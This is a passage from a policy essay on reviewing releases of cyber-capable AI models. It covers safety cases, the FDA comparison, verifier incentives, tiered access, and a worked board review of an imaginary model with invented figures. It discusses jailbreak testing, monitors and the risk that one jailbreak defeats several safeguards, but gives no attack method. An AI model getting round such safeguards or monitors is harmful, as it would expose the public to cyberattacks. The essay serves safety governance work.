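Any of these institutions would need a file that sets out why a release is safe enough, and a safety case could serve as that file. In a safety case, the developer makes a claim about a particular release, breaks it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and states its assumptions and remaining doubts. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that the nuclear and aviation industries have long had to show that something is safe before they use it.

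For a cyber-capable model on a paid service, the main claim might be that releasing it will not cause an unacceptable number of serious attacks. One supporting claim could be that users cannot get a complete attack past the safeguards, with jailbreak tests as evidence. Another could be that monitors would stop anyone who did, with staged attacks as evidence.

How the claims fit together matters as much as the evidence for each. Suppose reviewers are 90% confident in each of four independent claims. If the conclusion depends on all four, they should be only about 66% confident in it (0.9⁴). Now suppose harm occurs only if two safeguards both fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. The chance of harm is then 1% if the failures are independent, but they may not be, because one jailbreak might defeat both the misuse classifier and the monitor. Reviewers should therefore look hardest for a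 single cause that could invalidate several claims at once.

The developer writes the safety case and wants the release, so somebody else should write the case against releasing the model. It would also help if the safety case clearly named each required safeguard. ARI mentions the allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards that some people argued its High cyber rating required, and such a list would have made that dispute easier to settle.

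ARI also explains that safety cases are not sufficient because they govern only the developer's own decisions, including whether to publish weights. They don't stop capabilities from spreading when rivals make the same research advances or train their own models on a company's outputs. Even a perfect safety case for Mythos Preview would not have delayed the next Chinese open-weight model. The file should therefore include a forecast of when attackers will have a substitute, and a date after which nobody should rely on that forecast.

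### The comparison with drug approval

In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts its evidence that the drug is safe and effective. Access widens in stages, from a few volunteers to thousands of trial patients, and some seriously ill people can get a drug before approval. The FDA can also withdraw an approval if new dangers appear.

All of this carries over fairly well. A developer knows far more about its model than anyone else, so it makes sense to ask the developer for the evidence. Vetted defenders correspond to patients with early access. A model on a hosted service is even easier to withdraw. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 within about five hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter.

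FDA-style review would be too slow for AI models. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months, after years of trials. Open-weight models are about four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, so attackers could download an equivalent model before such a review ended. Sexton cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia had begun using it. A regulator also could not withdraw a model once its weights were published.

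A deeper difference from drugs is that AI has no agreed dose whose harm a trial could measure. In a drug trial, doctors give patients a known amount and count the side effects. A model used for cyberattacks mostly harms people other than its users, and the amount of harm depends on criminals who adapt to whatever stops them, so no trial before release can count the victims. A drug also keeps the same formula after approval, whereas developers constantly change a model's safeguards and the tools it can use. An approval would therefore have to cover the model together with its safeguards and access rules, and a large change to any of them would need another review.

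### Political pressure, delay and conflicts of interest

An official who can block a model for safety reasons can also block it to punish a company. Sexton worries about this in a system run by CAISI, and the FRONTIER Act leaves the final decision to the Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet. The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published methods for making one, so a Secretary who publishes none can skip the assessment. A better rule would require CAISI to publish its findings, with dangerous details removed, before the Secretary decides, so that the public would know if the Secretary overruled the testers.

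Delay is easier to control, because a law can set a deadline and a default outcome if reviewers miss it. Without a deadline, reviewers have a reason to be slow, because people will blame them for a disaster they allowed, but hardly anyone will notice a flaw that defenders never found because they lacked the model. For a hosted service, the developer could go ahead if reviewers had not decided within 30 days, since reviewers could still order a shutdown later. For open weights, a missed deadline should count as a refusal, because a mistaken release would be permanent.

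Rules can also protect large companies from competition. If a review cost $5 million, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, and one with $50 million would spend 10%. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by requiring verifiers only for the largest companies, but this would exempt a small laboratory with a very dangerous model. Industry critics still object, including one quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* who calls the June draft's auditing regime "aggressive". A public fund for reviewing small developers' models would let a law cover these developers without driving them out of business.

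The developer would choose and pay its verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. Fathom proposes that verifiers compete under a common standard and that the government be able to revoke the licence of any verifier whose work is inadequate. The threat of revocation is weak if only a disaster reveals bad work. If a careless verifier approved five models, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, it would keep its licence for about 20 years on average. The bill provides a better check by letting the government order a repeat assessment at any time. Having the government assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on all developers would be safer still, because no verifier could then win business by being lenient.

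CAISI's most immediate problem is a lack of expertise, and it cannot regularly review every leading model on its present budget. Private verifiers could pay higher salaries and hire specialists for particular tests. But they would compete with CAISI for the same few experts, so passing the FRONTIER Act without increasing CAISI's budget could leave the government unable to check the verifiers' work.

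No US institution can stop a foreign developer from publishing weights. This limits what a review can achieve, but restricting a closed model still gives defenders some time. Reviewers can also take foreign substitutes into account, and they should usually approve an American model if an equally dangerous one is already free to download.

### Tiered and allied access

A review board could let some people use a model without releasing it to everyone. Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of access in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Models for learning would have limited abilities, and anyone could download them. Users would have to register for the more capable models for research and business. Developers would not publish the weights of the most capable models, and only vetted organisations could use these models, through services that record what each user does.

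An independent body would assign each model to a tier according to its abilities, how much it does without supervision, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The model would go in the highest tier indicated by any one factor. This would stop a developer from placing a dangerous model in a lower tier by calling it educational, but it could also be too restrictive. Toh and Jain would move a model toward the top tier if it works for long periods with authority to act alone. Many ordinary programmers already use such coding agents, and under a strict reading they would have to join vetted organisations to keep using them.

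Toh and Jain suggest that an international body publish common criteria for the tiers, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. The plan is weaker than this comparison suggests, because a company that ignores an internet protocol can't connect to everyone else, while one that ignores an access tier gains customers.

A smaller group of allies could do more. Their testing institutes could accept one another's results, building on the joint US and British test of Kimi K3. Each government could nominate hospitals, power companies and software maintainers for early access, using criteria all members had agreed on. This would address the European complaint that one American company had chosen who could prepare. The US government could still use export controls to cut off foreign users, so allies would want it to promise them notice and a hearing first.

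### A worked review

Suppose Congress has created a five-member release board that decides by majority vote. CAISI tests models for the board, the developer submits a safety case, and a separate team argues against release. On 1 March 2027, a company asks to release Heron, an imaginary model with strong cyber abilities, and the board has 30 days to decide. All the figures below are invented.

| Question | Evidence | Answer |
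|---|---|---|
| What can Heron do alone? | 20 runs on a poorly defended network and 20 on a well-defended one | 14 successes and 1. The true rate on the well-defended network could be as high as 25%. |
| What do attackers already have? | The same tests on the best open-weight model | 5 successes and 0. Forecasters expect it to catch up around 1 August. |
| Do the safeguards hold? | Two weeks of attempts by outside experts | The experts got answers to single questions but no complete attack. |
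| Could someone steal the weights? | A four-week practice break-in | No theft, and one serious gap, which the company repaired. |
| Can defenders use a head start? | Repair records from software makers and hospitals | Makers write a patch in three weeks, and hospitals install it in three months. |
| Who loses if the board refuses? | Statements from customers and small security firms | Mostly people who would use Heron for ordinary work. |

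The board then estimates what each option would do in its first three months. It expects that 2,000 people would attempt a serious attack using an unrestricted Heron, and that the model would raise each person's chance of success from 2% to 6%. That makes 80 extra successful attacks, costing an average of $5 million each. The board assumes that safeguards would prevent 95% of these extra attacks and that only ten would-be attackers would get through vetting.

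| Option | Extra attacks | Harm | Benefit | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Heron internal | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Vetted defenders only | 0.4 | $2 million | $70 million | $68 million |
| Public service without cyber functions, full version for vetted defenders | 4.4 | $22 million | $370 million | $348 million |
| Public service with all functions | 80 | $400 million | $400 million | $0 |
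| Open weights | More than 80 | More than $400 million | $450 million | Less than $50 million |

Combining a limited public service with full access for defenders does much better than the other options. It would still do best if the safeguards prevented only half of the attacks. A public service with all functions would do better only if Heron raised an attacker's chance of success by less than about 0.3 percentage points instead of four. That could happen once attackers had a good substitute for Heron.

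The table leaves out very large disasters. If the leading option also carried more than about a 1 in 290,000 chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm would exceed the benefit. Two members think the chance is higher and vote to give Heron only to vetted defenders. The other three think it is lower, partly because the company can switch Heron off within hours. They can't test who is right, so both sides publish their estimates and reasons, as the biosecurity board did over the H5N1 papers.

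The majority approves the combined option on these conditions:

- Vetted defenders get Heron on 1 April. The public service starts on 1 May if outside experts have still not managed a complete attack.
- The company publishes its criteria for choosing defenders and reserves places for small hospitals and volunteer maintainers.
- It sends a tested patch with each serious flaw that Heron finds, wherever it can.
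- It tells the board within 72 hours if anyone steals the weights or finds a jailbreak that allows a complete attack.
- The same monitoring covers the company's own staff when they use Heron.
- The company does not publish the weights.

The board sets its next review for 30 June, a month before it expects attackers to have a substitute, and will meet sooner if an open-weight model catches up early. The limits on the hosted service expire on 30 June unless a majority renews them and explains why. The ban on publishing the weights stays until the board votes to lift it, so a missed deadline cannot lead to a permanent release.
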